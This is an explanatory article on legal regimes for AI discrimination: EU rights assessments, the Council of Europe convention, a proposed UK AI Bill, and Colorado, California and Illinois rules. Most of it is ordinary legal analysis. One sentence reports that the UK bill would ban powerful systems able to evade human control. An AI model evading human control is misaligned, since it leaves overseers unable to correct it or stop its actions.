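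The argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is a fair argument, because under a vague duty companies spend money without knowing what to test. But the delay also widens a gap in the Act. If a private company's system is on the market before the duties begin, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and never significantly changed could stay outside these duties indefinitely, though general equality law would still apply to it.

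### Rating each right separately

Article 27 of the Act also requires some users to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that score people for credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the authorities. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with software like Workday's does not have to do this. The assessment is not on the Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, at least as passed in 2024, so each country decides on the penalty.

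*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for such assessments, set out in a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research department. An assessor takes each right in turn and rates the risk as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to undo. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights.

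This is how it might look for the invented bank with its strict threshold. The ratings are only one plausible judgement.

| Right | Likelihood and reach | Severity and difficulty of repair | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The bank wrongly refuses 57 of 190 creditworthy minority applicants every month | A refusal can cost someone a home or a business, and the bank never learns of its mistake | Very high |
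| Consumer protection | Refused applicants receive no reasons | Staff can supply reasons afterwards | Medium |
| Data protection | Few employees can open the files | A leak would be serious but is unlikely | Low |
| Freedom of expression | The model uses nothing that applicants have written | No obvious harm | Low |

If the bank converted these ratings to numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, or "medium". It could lower the average by adding more rights that its model does not affect. Without averaging, the problem stays visible until the bank acts on it. The looser threshold would cut the wrongful refusals of minority applicants from 57 to 19, and an assessor might then lower the rating to "high". Creditworthy minority applicants would still be refused twice as often as creditworthy majority applicants.

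Data protection law already requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data, but the note argues that in practice these assessments pay little attention to other rights. A data protection officer might check that a bank stores postcodes lawfully and securely without asking which applicants its model refuses.

For the Dutch childcare model, the questions about severity would have been the most valuable. The worst harm came after the model flagged people, when officials demanded whole years of benefit back. Asking what happened to people after they were flagged would almost certainly have revealed this harm, which an assessment of the model alone would have missed.

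Two assessors using this method can reasonably disagree about whether a risk is medium or high, and no rating automatically obliges the bank to stop using its model. Mantelero wrote the note for researchers applying for EU funding, and it is not official guidance on the AI Act. Rijo points out that the note does not mention the 2026 amendment.

### The Council of Europe's convention and its complaint tool

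The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure that AI respects human rights, including equality, and that people can obtain a remedy. It binds only the states that ratify it. The United Kingdom has signed but not ratified it, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

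The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. It would have covered Accenture's work on Rotterdam's welfare model if the Netherlands had been a party at the time. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures, so the state decides whether those obligations cover a hiring tool that one private company sells to another. The treaty sets no fines for companies and has no court of its own.

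The Council of Europe adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 to help states carry out the required risk assessments. An organisation that wants to use a system first looks at the setting and decides how much scrutiny the system needs. It consults the people affected, rates the possible harm to their rights, and plans how to reduce it. It repeats the process as circumstances change. HUDERIA is voluntary, so a state can meet its obligations with another method.

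Assessments of this kind take place before anyone complains. For handling complaints, the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) introduces a step-by-step guide by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. The guide was published in September after two years of work with equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. It helps an equality body identify which systems played a part in a case, gather the necessary information, assess it legally and technically, and choose a remedy.

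The Breeze case, in which the Dutch Institute relied on the company's own assumptions, suggests that equality bodies need this kind of guidance. But a guide cannot force a company to hand over its data, and nobody will open a case about an AI system unless someone suspects that one was involved.

### The British argument about who should pay

The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks British law puts the burden on the wrong party when it lets developers pass liability to users. In a hypothetical case, a small employer licenses a screening tool for £5,000 a year under a contract that limits the maker's liability to one year's fee. The tool unfairly rejects older applicants, and a tribunal awards 20 of them £8,000 each. The employer, which never saw the training data and could not examine the model, owes £160,000 and can recover only £5,000 from the maker.

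UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the committee's case for an AI Bill. Existing laws apply mainly once a system is in use, and regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block it. The Bill would require everyone in the supply chain to look for risks to human rights, with stricter duties for those with more control and for uses that could do more harm. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and a single regulator could punish those who break the rules.

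Users would also have to disclose significant uses of AI and explain them. The committee would ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. Rijo reports that the ban would also cover very powerful systems that could evade human control. That provision has little to do with bias and may make the bill harder to pass. The committee also says that a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself. The Dutch case illustrates the problem, because staff followed up the model's flags without knowing the reasons for them.

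Advance approval would have mattered most for the police's retrospective facial recognition. A regulator could have demanded error rates by race and sex before forces began searching custody photographs, and made a minimum threshold a condition of approval. The police chiefs would then have needed permission to lower the threshold again in 2024.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, took a different view in evidence to the committee, published by UK Parliament. Narayan said that developers are already subject to data protection and equality law, and that liability is the same whether a technology is AI or an older statistical method. The St George's case partly supports this. The Race Relations Act was enough to condemn a computer program in 1988, although Parliament had not passed it with such programs in mind. But the program had been in use for years by then, and it came to light partly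 by chance.

Some lawyers also think existing law is adequate. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), its central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* adds that companies will still divide the risk between them mainly by contract, and that negligence is the likely basis for a claim where no contract applies.

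The law firm Mills & Reeve describes an example from the statement in which a hospital trust uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust remains liable to its patient and cannot blame the developer, but it may be able to recover some of the money from the developer afterwards. This is good for the patient because she can sue the organisation that treated her without having to find out who trained the model.

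It does less to address the committee's complaint that large developers dictate the contracts, because a contract can exclude the right to recover money as well as cap the maker's liability. The statement also concerns compensation after the event, which requires a person to know that a system harmed her. A regulator can fine the maker or refuse to let the system onto the market without her knowing this.

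The government had two months to reply to the committee. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complains that the government missed the 14 November deadline.

### Colorado replaces its ban with notices

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law against algorithmic discrimination. The law would have required makers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Users would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess the impact of their systems. The law firm Lathrop GPM writes in *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* that businesses criticised these duties as too broad.

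Colorado's AI rules never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Within weeks the state legislature replaced the law, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers software that materially influences decisions on jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the main duties. Makers must tell users a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits. Users must tell people that they use such a system and, if a decision goes against someone, explain the system's role within 30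 days. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines this human review unusually well. The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and may not default to that output. The Dutch officials would not have met this standard, because they received flagged files with no reasons. But users have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a large employer rejects 10,000 applicants and 500 of them ask for a review, at 20 minutes each the reviews would take about 167 hours, which the employer may well call unreasonable.

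In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home because of automated software deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. The act lets an applicant learn the types and sources of the data, but gives her no right to correct a score or a prediction. With the American health-care score, a patient like Ruth would learn that the hospital had used her insurance records, but she would find every bill correct and have nothing to dispute.

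The larger weakness is that each notice covers one person, but indirect discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares groups. Ten thousand people could each receive an accurate letter, and none would learn from it that the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. The impact assessments in the 2024 law would have given companies a reason to make that comparison.

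The new act also leaves out advertising, so it would not have covered Facebook's delivery of job ads. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which could exempt welfare models like those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Anyone who suffers discrimination can still sue under older laws, and the act contains rules for dividing fault between maker and user in such cases. Those rules address the British committee's complaint more directly than anything now in force in Britain.

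Businesses object even to this reduced version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state has not estimated what its rules would cost. The final rules will appear shortly before companies must comply, and the attorney general's only concession is a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least a year's delay, a grace period or staged compliance dates. Its complaint about timing is reasonable, because companies can't design a notice until the rules on its content are final. Amsterdam paid €35,000 for an outside review of Smart Check, which would be a trivial cost for a company like Workday but a serious one for a firm with ten employees. The Colorado act applies to both.

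### Four state rules compared

California and Illinois have taken different approaches, and two of their rules still forbid discriminatory results.

| Rule | In effect from | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment rules | 1 October 2025 | Employers and their agents may not use automated systems that discriminate, and must keep the records for four years | The state and individuals |
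| Illinois's employment law | 1 January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use AI for decisions about jobs | The state and individuals |
| California's privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses must give notice before software replaces human decisions, and offer an opt-out or an appeal | The state |
| Colorado's act | 1 January 2027 | Makers must supply documentation, and users must give notice, reasons and a chance of human review | The state |

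The Illinois law, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect, expressly bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. It would prohibit the invented bank's mistake if an employer made it. The general ban on discriminatory effects covers other proxies.

California's employment rules treat bias testing as relevant evidence when an employer defends itself. This could weaken the advice to keep such tests under legal privilege, because a company that wants to use its tests as evidence would normally have to show them to the other side.

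California's privacy rules are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. The rules would not cover an employer whose recruiters actually meet these conditions, even if the recruiters almost always follow the software's ranking. In Colorado, the same employer would be covered if the ranking affected the outcome.

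The California rules also exempt employers from offering an opt-out or an appeal when a hiring tool only assesses people's ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers can hardly rely on this exemption without testing the tool, so the exemption may encourage bias testing more than the notices do.

### Whether bans on unequal results distort the truth

President Trump's administration opposes rules of this kind. In an executive order of April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The order did not repeal the laws, so Mobley can still sue Workday, but it leaves more of the enforcement to people who can afford a lawyer. In another order, in December 2025, Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results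 to avoid different outcomes for different groups. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 again named the Colorado ban, which the state had already repealed.

This charge is wrong in several cases where people found bias. When researchers changed the target of the health-care score, the model identified more chronic illness, and nobody had to falsify a prediction. A facial recognition program becomes more accurate when it stops confusing Black women with one another. Correcting the uneven labels at the invented bank would also bring its model's predictions closer to what customers actually did.

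The charge is stronger where the groups actually differ in what the system predicts. To have equal false positive rates and equally reliable warnings across groups, COMPAS would have had to miss far more of the Black defendants who reoffended. In the garage example, the advertiser lost some clicks when the vacancy was shown to equal numbers of men and women. Google also overcorrected its image generator without any law requiring it to. A law that required equal results regardless of the facts would produce more such errors.

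Colorado's 2024 law did not require companies to adjust their results. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so companies could justify a difference, as they can under Europe's ban on indirect discrimination. A cautious company might still adjust its results to avoid a lawsuit, since it cannot know which justification a court will accept. Clearer guidance on acceptable justifications would reduce that pressure, while a ban on considering group results would also stop companies from finding errors like the one in the health-care score.

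This objection applies much less to Colorado's new act, because telling an applicant that software ranked her does not require anyone to change the ranking. It applies more to the Illinois law, which still holds employers responsible for the software's effect.
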